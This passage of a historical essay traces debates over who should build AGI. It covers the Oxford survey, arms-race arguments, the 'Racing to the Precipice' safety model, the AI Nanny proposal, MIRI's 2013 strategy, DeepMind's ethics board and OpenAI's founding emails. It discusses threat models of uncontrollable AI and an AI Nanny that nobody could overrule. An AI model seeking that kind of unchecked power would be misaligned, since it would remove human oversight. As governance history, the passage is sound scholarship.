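Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled attendees at the Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford on 16 January 2011 for their *Machine Intelligence Survey*, and 35 people, about 41% of those present, returned forms. Participants were asked which type of organisation was most likely to develop human-level machine intelligence first. They divided their probability among industry, academia, the military or government, a small independent group or individual, an open-source project, and "other". Industry, academia and the military received the most, with no statistically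 significant difference among them. With only 35 forms, the survey could have missed a fairly large difference, so this doesn't mean that participants thought the three equally likely.

The Oxford question was about likelihood and the AGI-09 question was about danger, so neither directly measured who participants thought *should* build AGI. A person could consistently think the military both the most likely builder and the worst. The Oxford answers were still bad news for SIAI, because participants generally gave small groups less chance than large organisations. There was also a hint about preferences, since people who gave open-source projects a higher chance of getting there first also tended to expect an extremely good outcome, with a correlation of 0.64. They may have thought openness would make AGI safer, or optimists may simply like open source. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking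 the whole poll with "a large grain of salt", because the participants had selected themselves and some had come in groups that probably shared opinions.

### States as rivals

Hibbard had wanted governments to police AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher at SIAI, considered what would happen if they raced to build it. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) started from a common objection to regulation, that countries compete and that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had failed. Shulman asked how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons. In April 2011, he and Armstrong published the outline of a longer paper on the same question.

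They argued that a race for AI could be winner-take-all. A country whose drones are slightly out of date can still deter an attack with its old nuclear weapons. But an intelligence explosion would speed up all military research, so even a short delay could leave a country many generations of weapons behind. For illustration, if AI did ten years of weapons research in a month, a country that got it three months late would be thirty years behind. Delays of that length are plausible, since the first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it.

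AI might also cause a catastrophe while people are still developing it, whereas a nuclear weapon is dangerous mainly if somebody uses it. The Manhattan Project's scientists considered whether a test could set the atmosphere alight, but calculated that this was extremely improbable. There is therefore little historical evidence on whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon because building it might kill everybody. In an AI race, the winning country would get most of the benefit, while all countries would suffer from an accident. Shulman and Armstrong added that the countries with the most optimistic or careless view of the risk would be most likely to take the lead, whether or not they were right.

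This makes an AI treaty more valuable than a nuclear one, but also harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, recognisable equipment. Shulman and Armstrong thought AI needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines all over every member country. A state that cheated successfully might also become too powerful to punish. Shulman and Armstrong hoped early AI systems could help with enforcement. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals, describes Shulman's idea of machine inspectors that could look at everything but report only violations, which would protect each country's other secrets. This would work only if every country trusted the inspectors, and making an AI that deserves such trust is much of the original problem.

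In a comment on the outline, one reader mentioned IBM and asked whether a corporate arms race deserved consideration too. The race that developed over the following decade was mainly among companies. Researchers who wrote about races in these years usually had states in mind because their best historical example was the atomic bomb.

Brian Tomasik, who wrote about reducing suffering in the far future, argued in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013, revised until 2016) that powerful countries would not let private AI research continue indefinitely once they saw it as a matter of national security. If the US military wasn't already ahead in secret, he wrote, it "would confiscate the project from Google or Facebook". He thought American officials were generally slow with computers but cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as evidence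 of what they could do when they tried.

He allowed three exceptions. AI might take off before any government realised what was coming, the developers might stay hidden for long enough, or they might move to a country that would protect them. He doubted the last because other countries would probably put pressure on the host, as they do with countries that shelter terrorists.

If Tomasik's prediction is right, the choice between a nonprofit and a company only determines who develops AGI until a government takes over. He feared that governments would miss the dangers or use AI for totalitarian ends. But he also thought a race among governments could easily be better than a "Wild West" race among a dozen private developers, who might find it impossible to coordinate. The leading developers in 2026 are still companies, which counts against an early takeover, though one could still happen later.

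A few people went further and wanted the military to build AI. In March 2012, LessWrong published *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a list of strategic questions that included how to reduce the risk of an arms race. One commenter, who was close to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, answered that military development should have priority over commercial and academic development "if possible", but gave no reason. The commenter also recommended that companies own shares in one another, which Hanson had listed in 2008 among the things that keep competitors close together.

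Tomasik worried that writing about an arms race might help start one. A friend had warned him that governments would take the idea seriously and begin earlier. He published anyway, partly because powerful AI was already familiar from films and partly because governments that think about a problem decades ahead have more time to negotiate. He also quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States might prevent the creation of AI. They generally thought it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

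### The mathematics of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument into a simple mathematical model. It has these parts:

- There are n teams, and each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI. Precautions therefore cost speed, though they matter less if μ is large, because skill then decides most races.
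- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own.

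Suppose there are two teams, each knows both teams' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − D, which gives it an expected value of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s − D ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

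With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower would get 0.2 by overtaking and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by holding back, so it has no reason to race. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower could get almost 0.4 by overtaking but only 0.3 by holding back, so it would overtake. The danger rises even if the follower never cuts its precautions, because the possibility that it might is enough to make the leader cut its own. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could be completely safe.

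If instead no team knows even its own capability, cutting safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so this raises the team's expected payoff by εse/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. The table applies the paper's formulas to the case where μ is 1.

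| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them make a race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does knowing where the teams stand. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues thought organisations in 2013 mostly lacked this knowledge, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. If so, a race would become more dangerous as AGI came nearer and teams learned where they stood.

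However, extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and if capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner is then more likely to be a team so capable that it doesn't need to take risks.

"Racing to the Precipice" recommended building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams into joint projects. In its model, merging all the teams into one removes the danger completely, since a team without rivals gains nothing by cutting precautions. But this result depends on the assumption that a team can always make its AI completely safe by taking more time, which Yudkowsky had stopped believing by 2003. A joint project would give its researchers more time, but the model cannot show that they would know how to use that time to make AI safe.

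The model also leaves out what the winner does with its power, and it assumes that all teams understand the risk equally well, although Shulman and Armstrong had worried about teams that didn't. It poses a problem for arms control too. Inspections might reduce enmity by building trust, but each side would also learn how far ahead the other is. The authors noticed a version of this problem when they warned that secrecy could make agreements harder to reach.

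### Bostrom's case for collaboration

Bostrom brought these ideas to a much larger audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that collaboration would reduce haste, leave more money for safety, lower the risk of war and help researchers share ideas about keeping a superintelligence under control. He thought it would probably also spread the benefits more fairly, because more people would have a claim on them from the start.

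He thought a joint project would be difficult. An international one would have to keep its work secret from outsiders while letting its members check on one another, and he considered the possibility of physically isolating its staff. Collaboration could also take a looser form than a single laboratory. He proposed a "common good principle" that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could begin by promising to share any profits above some enormous level, such as a trillion dollars a year. Companies would give up little by promising this early, when none expected to make so much money, and voluntary promises could later become law.

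Bostrom had said that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that they also wouldn't share what they learned about making it more powerful, so competition might slow progress as well as make it less safe. He was unsure which effect was larger. The same doubt applies to a joint project, which would combine the best researchers and their computers and could reach AGI sooner than any member would alone, unless it chose to slow down because it had no rivals.

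In arguing for collaboration, Bostrom also focuses more on how the builders should behave than on who they should be. A single company, a group of companies, an alliance or the United Nations could adopt the common good principle. This made the principle easy to agree with, but a promise to serve all humanity is hard to enforce against an organisation that has a superintelligence.

It is hard to say how many people the arms-race argument convinced, because the written case for joint projects came largely from a few people who worked together. Shulman and Armstrong wrote the arms-control outline, and they wrote the race model with Bostrom, who also helped to run the Oxford survey. Sotala and Yampolskiy provide some evidence of wider agreement. Although Sotala worked for MIRI, as SIAI was called by then, he and Yampolskiy generally supported regulation and called an AGI arms race one of the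 worst possible scenarios. They admitted that they didn't know what kind of regulation would work.

### Goertzel's open source and his AI Nanny

Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Ben Goertzel favoured cooperating on safe AGI as open-source software instead of regulating AGI. He doubted that regulation would come in time, because nobody could draw a clear line between AGI and ordinary AI, and because the economic benefits were obvious while the long-term risks were speculative. He thought governments might act after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement as startling as the first satellite, but full AGI might then arrive before they could negotiate a treaty. He also saw an argument for developing AGI early, while computers and tools were still primitive enough for progress to be slow. Hibbard had also recommended open source, but alongside regulation.

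In the race model, open development can make a race safer by making the teams friendlier, but it also adds danger by shrinking the leader's lead. If everyone has the same code, the lead, D, is close to 0, so the leader's safety, D/e, is also close to 0 unless enmity falls too. A lead of 0.02 with enmity of 0.05 is exactly as dangerous as a lead of 0.2 with enmity of 0.5, so openness makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Goertzel could reasonably reply that people who work on a shared project do become friendlier, but a government or a criminal could copy the code without joining the community.

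In 2012 he also explored a proposal that sounds like the opposite, a global "AI Nanny" that humanity might build to delay the singularity until people understood it better. The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and have access to surveillance systems worldwide. It would stop anyone from developing dangerous technology, avoid improving itself quickly and hand over control to a more intelligent system within 200 years.

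This would solve the enforcement problem that had troubled Shulman and Armstrong, and it would give researchers a lot of time. But the Nanny would need to have the right goals, keep them and give up power when the time came. Those are hard requirements for a system that nobody could overrule, and they resemble the ones Yudkowsky had set for a Friendly AI. Its builders would also need a lead over everyone else, which is hard to combine with publishing the code.

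Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, made a more modest proposal. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, an organisation would fund teams working on safe AGI as a venture capitalist would, supporting the promising ones and dropping those that made no significant progress. This would have used competition, which is a danger in the race model, to find the best safety work.

### What MIRI meant to do in 2013

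On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, discussed MIRI's strategy with three critics from the effective altruism movement. Holden Karnofsky co-directed GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Jacob Steinhardt was a computer science graduate student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, who would later lead Anthropic, was a biophysicist there. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript, which omits some private matters, and a summary of their disagreements that all five approved.

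According to MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky said that civilisation didn't seem to be dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He added that this need not happen "in MIRI's basement", but it would have to happen in a project that was, from the beginning, far more concerned about safety than any that then existed. He saw little hope in handing a list of results to a careless AGI project thirty years later.

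Karnofsky thought the problem was much too hard for a team that Yudkowsky had trained himself. He wanted it to become an academic field like string theory, with a large and varied community of brilliant people. Muehlhauser conceded that it was reasonable to ask how a team at a nonprofit could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI. Yudkowsky answered, "I don't really process things in those terms." He said he looked at the problem and tried to direct resources towards it. This is a weak answer to Muehlhauser's question, because anyone whose plan depends on finishing first needs to explain how they will do it.

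His better objection to Karnofsky's alternative was that he couldn't see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody having learned to build an unsafe AGI five years earlier. He estimated that specifying the right goals was only 10% of the work, and that the other 90% was building the rest of the AI well enough that it would keep those goals as it improved itself. Muehlhauser concluded that publishing such work could help others build AGI. An open academic field would therefore be bad at keeping dangerous findings secret, even though it would be good at finding mistakes.

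Karnofsky replied that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed not to use it in certain ways until they were ready, and that the government had often taken control of it. He and Amodei thought it was fairly easy to get people to act on safety worries. Yudkowsky thought it was hard. He believed politicians could understand asteroids and some of the dangers of biotechnology, but not AI. Yet he wasn't attached to MIRI being the one to build Friendly AI. He said that if he learned the National Security Agency had a secret Friendly AI project far ahead of MIRI's, he would conclude that he had been wrong to think nobody was working on it.

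Much of the conversation was about technical questions whose answers largely determine who should build AGI. Yudkowsky thought safety had to be part of an AI's design from the ground up. If so, the people who care about safety have to build the AI or choose who does. Steinhardt thought this was a matter of degree, and that with more research one could add safety later. In that case, safety researchers can work almost anywhere and offer their results to whichever company or government is ahead. Amodei imagined that Google might build a visual system as good as the human one within 10 or 20 years, and doubted that an AI containing it would be dangerous merely because nobody fully understood the visual system. Karnofsky expected researchers to have better AI tools before they faced the hardest problems, and thought they should study those problems on real systems.

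Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had different expectations of neural networks. Yudkowsky said that they were still around, "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then distinguished the older networks, whose mystery people had admired, from newer ones that researchers tried to understand. Companies later built the leading AI systems on neural networks. Nobody at the meeting argued that a company should build AGI, though two of the five participants later worked for one.

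MIRI's official mission was changing at about this time. On its 2013 tax form, research, raising awareness and advising others all came before building an AI, which MIRI would do only "as necessary". Under this wording, MIRI would be satisfied if somebody else built AGI well. It could still build one itself, presumably in case nobody else would do it safely, but the form doesn't specify who would decide that this was necessary, or how.

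The change was less sudden than the tax forms suggest. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) already defined the mission as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society". It listed research problems, recruitment and fundraising, but no plan to build an AI. The institute would hire two more full-time researchers if annual fundraising grew by $500,000, which was sensible for a research institute but very little for an organisation that meant to build AGI before anyone else.

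Muehlhauser told the 2013 meeting why he had moved MIRI from strategic to technical research at the start of that year. Nobody else was making technical progress, he said, and technical problems attracted stronger researchers and more interest from universities. Other organisations, including FHI, had taken over much of the strategic work. He didn't cite an arms race as a reason or propose a joint project. MIRI's new wording and Bostrom's case for collaboration therefore look like separate developments, although both made it less important that one particular nonprofit build AGI.

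Yudkowsky's "just go do it" came in the same year as the new wording, so "as necessary" did not mark a decision to leave building AGI to others. He still expected that hardly anyone else would build it properly. That changed later, and after 2017 Bensinger, a member of MIRI's staff, wrote that "MIRI isn't an AGI shop".

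## 2010 to 2018: DeepMind and OpenAI start with promises about safety

### Shane Legg and the Singularity Institute

DeepMind was already three years old when Yudkowsky told his visitors in October 2013 that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem. One of DeepMind's founders, the New Zealand computer scientist Shane Legg, first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, according to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky did not yet think superintelligence was dangerous, but both men later came to believe it was. In 2011 Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

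Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed computer games, and Mustafa Suleyman, who had worked in public policy. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect them to Thiel, who was then funding the Singularity Institute. According to LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, Hassabis met Thiel at the institute's annual conference and secured his backing there. Wei Dai searched online for Yudkowsky's reasons for making the introduction and found none. In 2013 Yudkowsky still wanted MIRI, or a project like it, to build AGI, so the introduction doesn't show that he had come to favour companies.

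Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to MIRI, also invested. He later corrected an online claim that *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, explaining that his fund had missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. An investor with 1% cannot block a company's decisions. People who worried about AI had helped DeepMind get started, but they needed more than shares to have a say in what it did with AGI.

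### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, and the founders asked for safeguards as part of the deal. A LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, describes Suleyman as the founder keenest to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

9to5Google, summarising an investigation by the magazine *1843*, reports that Google and DeepMind signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the sale. It barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind made, "whenever it may be created". If so, the sale did not give Google control of the AGI that DeepMind's founders had set out to build. But the account of the board's powers comes from one unnamed person, and neither company has published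 the contract.

The agreement also had a practical weakness. The board would take over once AGI existed, so someone would first have to declare that it did. If DeepMind's systems improved gradually, Google could call each new version just a better product, and by most definitions of AGI it would have a reasonable case.

Google never announced who sat on the board. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes a DeepMind safety council that met only once, in 2015, at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk had invested in DeepMind, and his chief of staff, Sam Teller, recalled that Musk thought the council was "basically bullshit". Musk was not a neutral judge, since he helped to found a rival laboratory that December. It is unclear whether this council was the board named in the contract.

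DeepMind's founders apparently didn't think the 2014 terms were enough, because they spent years asking for more. They suggested giving DeepMind a nonprofit's legal structure because they believed that no single corporation should control such powerful AI, The Verge reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Another option was a partial spin-out, according to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). Google replied that independence made no sense after it had put so much money into the company, and ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

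DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Google wanted their team and another buyer might have bought it instead. Afterwards they relied on Google for salaries and computers, and the more Google spent each year, the better its argument for refusing their demands.

They had also obtained a promise that Google would not use their technology for military purposes. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes how Google later signed a Pentagon contract with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, had sent Hassabis a proposal for such restrictions. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, who did nothing with it before Google signed. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on the episode, points out that Hassabis had sold the company on the condition that something like this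 would not happen.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

A year after the sale, the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, held a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Hibbard, who had disagreed online for years, attended. So did Bostrom, Musk, DeepMind's three founders, and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google. The academics included Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. The organisers kept journalists out, and participants agreed not to reveal who said what.

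Many of them then signed an open letter calling for more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), which draws on its staff's attendance, notes that mainstream computer scientists had paid little attention to the subject before. Losing control of an advanced AI was one of many topics in a longer document linked from the letter, and GiveWell couldn't tell how many signatories thought that danger deserved research. Musk gave the institute $10 million to distribute in grants.

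The letter doesn't mention who should build AGI. The institute came closest to the question in its later request for proposals, where it invited research centres to compare possible AI policies for the whole world, a country or an organisation. The centres were to ask whether compliance could be verified and the rules enforced. These questions concern how to govern whoever builds AI. If participants discussed which builder they preferred, they did so off the record. The letter was meant to attract both professors and companies' staff, and naming a preferred builder would probably have lost it signatures.

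Cost alone had also made the older plan for a small nonprofit hard to take seriously. GiveWell put the budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million a year each. DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 were around $250 million, not counting computing, according to an estimate that Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's head of AI, later sent to Musk.

### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that might attract many of the top 50 or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, and the staff would be paid like employees of a successful start-up.

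Altman thought AGI was inevitable, though he gave no argument for this, and he was looking for the least bad builder. Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation", without asking why Altman thought AGI was inevitable.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles these messages from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and from what OpenAI published in reply. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* collects more that emerged as exhibits at the 2026 trial. The emails are better evidence than anyone's memories, because the founders wrote them at the time and mostly to one another. But each side had reasons to choose the emails that helped it, and some passages are blacked out. One reader of the archive suspected that the frankest talk about power happens by phone, where it leaves no record. Another replied that the founders had thought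 about the issues at length, and that Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

In June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. Seven to ten people would start work on the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future with power spread out seemed safest. Altman suggested that he, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz govern the project. If it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, the five would decide. The researchers would get shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman also wanted to delay a public letter about regulation until the project had started. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

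This plan was meant to prevent a concentration of power, but it left the hardest decisions about AGI to five rich, unelected people. The people who proposed it seem to have assumed that their own good intentions made this safe. Hibbard had criticized SIAI for the same assumption in 2003.

OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit partly on principle. In drafts of the launch announcement, Altman and Musk wrote that an organisation that did not have to earn returns could concentrate on benefiting humanity. Being a nonprofit also helped with hiring. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, wanted to enter the field as a neutral group that talked about "humanity winning" rather than any one company, and he thought this was the best way to become a leading laboratory. Musk had doubts from the start, and on 20 November he wrote that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better, since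 paying staff in Y Combinator stock made their incentives less clear. OpenAI later said that a nonprofit had felt right at the time, but that it came to need a structure that could attract more capital.

The organisation launched as OpenAI on 11 December 2015. Musk had insisted on announcing $1 billion in commitments, because $100 million would "sound hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. The nonprofit never received close to that. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) quotes OpenAI's own figures of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

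### Should AI be open?

Six days after the launch, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?" He argued that openness would let the most careless developer set the pace. He imagined a careful scientist, Dr Good, competing with Dr Amoral, who wants to finish first and doesn't think about safety. If Dr Good has a lead, he can use it to work out how to control his AI before he switches it on. But if everybody publishes everything, he has no lead, and Dr Amoral can take the latest design, skip the precautions and run it on a bigger computer.

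OpenAI's founders said that if someone used AI for evil, many other people with equally powerful AIs would stop him, just as the decent majority restrains the dangerous few today. Alexander thought this could work if AI improved slowly and did what its owners wanted, but he expected neither. In a fast takeoff, one system would be far ahead before the others could respond. And if AI is hard to control, the decent majority can't rely on their AIs either, so having more AIs adds to the danger. He accepted that if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, openness would stop any one owner from becoming too powerful, but he thought the founders were betting everything on those conditions.

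On 2 January 2016 somebody sent Musk a link to the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Sutskever, who had left Google to join them, replied within the hour. He agreed with the essay that in a hard takeoff, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware. As they got closer to building AI, he wrote, it would make sense to be less open. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied, "Yup."

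Sutskever's answer meets part of the objection, because publishing research on simple image classifiers in 2016 wasn't going to give anyone a superintelligence. But his answer depends on a laboratory recognising that it is getting close to superintelligence in time to stop publishing, and Alexander was worried about takeoffs that happen with little warning. Sutskever also wrote about someone "unscrupulous", whereas Dr Amoral may be a pleasant person who has underestimated the problem.

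Bostrom made a more detailed case in his 2017 paper on openness. He separated openness about source code, scientific results and data from openness about safety methods, capabilities and goals. In the short term he expected most kinds to do good, since more people could use what already existed. Near the end of a race, however, sharing code and science leaves the leader less room for precautions. If a precaution makes a system a third less capable, a developer whose system is twice as good as its nearest rival's can take the precaution and stay ahead, but a developer whose system is only 10% better would fall behind.

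His paper supports publishing some things and withholding others, which is roughly where OpenAI ended up. He argued that openness makes it harder for one group to monopolise advanced AI. It also probably brings AI sooner, which may be good for people alive today who would otherwise die before they could benefit. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations will care much more about whether humanity survives than about a few years' delay. Openness about safety methods and a project's goals looked good to him from both points of view.

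In January 2018, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since moved to Tesla, raised a more practical problem with openness. A large company can copy a published algorithm almost immediately and run it on far more computers. He told Musk that if OpenAI kept publishing but couldn't seriously compete with Google, the company it existed to counterbalance, it might be helping Google "for free".

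The founders' statements over these years show how their position developed.

| Date | What they wrote | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | They would keep discussing which work to open-source | Musk |
| November 2015 | The board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity | Musk |
| December 2015 | They would spread AI technology "as broadly as possible" | Draft of the public launch |
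| January 2016 | They should share less science as AI gets closer | One another |
| March 2016 | They would give research away for now, but perhaps not dangerous technology | A fact-checker at *Wired* |
| April 2018 | They expected safety and security concerns to reduce publishing | The public, in OpenAI's Charter |

The founders privately doubted complete openness before the launch, so criticism didn't convert them from it to secrecy. They mainly changed how much of that doubt they expressed in public, and people who joined or donated because of the name had some reason to feel misled. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls that worry misplaced in retrospect, but says it led OpenAI to start releasing stronger systems step by step. He still writes of putting AI "in the hands of as many people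 as possible", by which he now means letting them use it without showing them how it works.

### Money and control in 2017

In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, which came from top people, and that large clusters of computers mattered less. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, writing that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He explained that a university laboratory could once keep up with Google because a bigger cluster only let Google run more experiments. Now researchers could join hundreds of processors to run a single experiment 100 times larger than before, and the smallest competitive cluster was 10 to 100 times bigger. In July he asked for an increase from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 and guessed that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware in all.

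That month Brockman reported that Musk had said a nonprofit was the right choice early on but perhaps no longer was. Brockman said he and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July, Musk sent them a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI and warned that China would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed. Brockman answered that OpenAI should be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a company from 2018 and later a "government project", at a date he left open. Tomasik had predicted that governments would take over from private developers, and at least one of OpenAI's leaders was apparently planning for that.

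They then had to decide who would control the company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with more than half the shares and "initial control". He said his influence would quickly fall to about a quarter as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. Shivon Zilis, who advised him, recorded that the other side had one fixed demand, an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI.

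On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been wrong to hold back several important concerns for fear of harming the relationship. They told Musk that the proposed structure would give him a path to absolute control, and that although he said he didn't want it, he had shown them during the negotiation how much control mattered to him. OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create, so they argued that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. They told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and asked how AGI connected to his political goals.

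They admitted that they had kept quiet about control partly because they expected their shares to make them rich within two or three years. The letter is unusually good evidence because people rarely volunteer such things about themselves. It also shows that, before the company existed, the prospect of money could easily distract even founders who had set out to prevent a concentration of power.

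Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying there as a nonprofit. They agreed, and Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. According to Zilis, Altman said that the plan for a company had annoyed Karnofsky, who had possibly offered more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. The agreement didn't solve the problem of cost. By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He endorsed Karpathy's suggestion of attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research. The others refused, and Musk left the board in February. A year later OpenAI created a for-profit arm.

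### How much depended on fear of Google

Altman raised the fear of Google in his first email, before any proposal about structure, and it recurred for years. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of "their one mind to rule the world philosophy". In December 2018 he lamented that humanity's future was in the hands of "Demis". The first published version concealed the name, but the Tech Emails Files, an index of the trial exhibits, shows it.

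The emails make it clear that Musk feared Hassabis, but much less clear why. Readers of the archive who wondered what Hassabis had done could point only to his position and his skill at *Diplomacy*, a board game that rewards well-timed betrayal. Musk has since said that his alarm came from arguments with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he says called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about machines. Meanwhile, DeepMind's founders were telling Google that no single corporation should control their work. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI feared much the same thing, and each group asked the world to rely on them to prevent it.

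In the released emails, nobody argues that a company is more likely than a nonprofit to make AGI safe. Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" in January 2018, so he wanted to try to remain a nonprofit. The argument for a company was that it could raise the money OpenAI needed to catch up with Google. So fear of Google, which had led to OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit, later helped turn it into a company. Musk is a partial exception, since he had leaned towards a company from the beginning and would have accepted control by Tesla, which owes its duties to shareholders. He seems to have objected more to Google having control than to corporate control in general.

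Rivalry and ambition could also explain some of this. A frightening opponent helps with raising money and recruiting, and Musk often mentioned Google in his emails when he wanted his colleagues to hire faster. But he expressed the fear in private as well as in public, and Sutskever and Brockman used it against him when forgetting it would have been more convenient.

Fear of a leading AGI company does not explain DeepMind's founding, because no such company existed in 2010. DeepMind's founders needed investors, and later a buyer with a lot of computing power. They repeatedly tried to escape ordinary corporate control, which suggests that they formed a company to pay for the work, not because they thought a company should own AGI.

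### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI made an unusual promise in its Charter, published in April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

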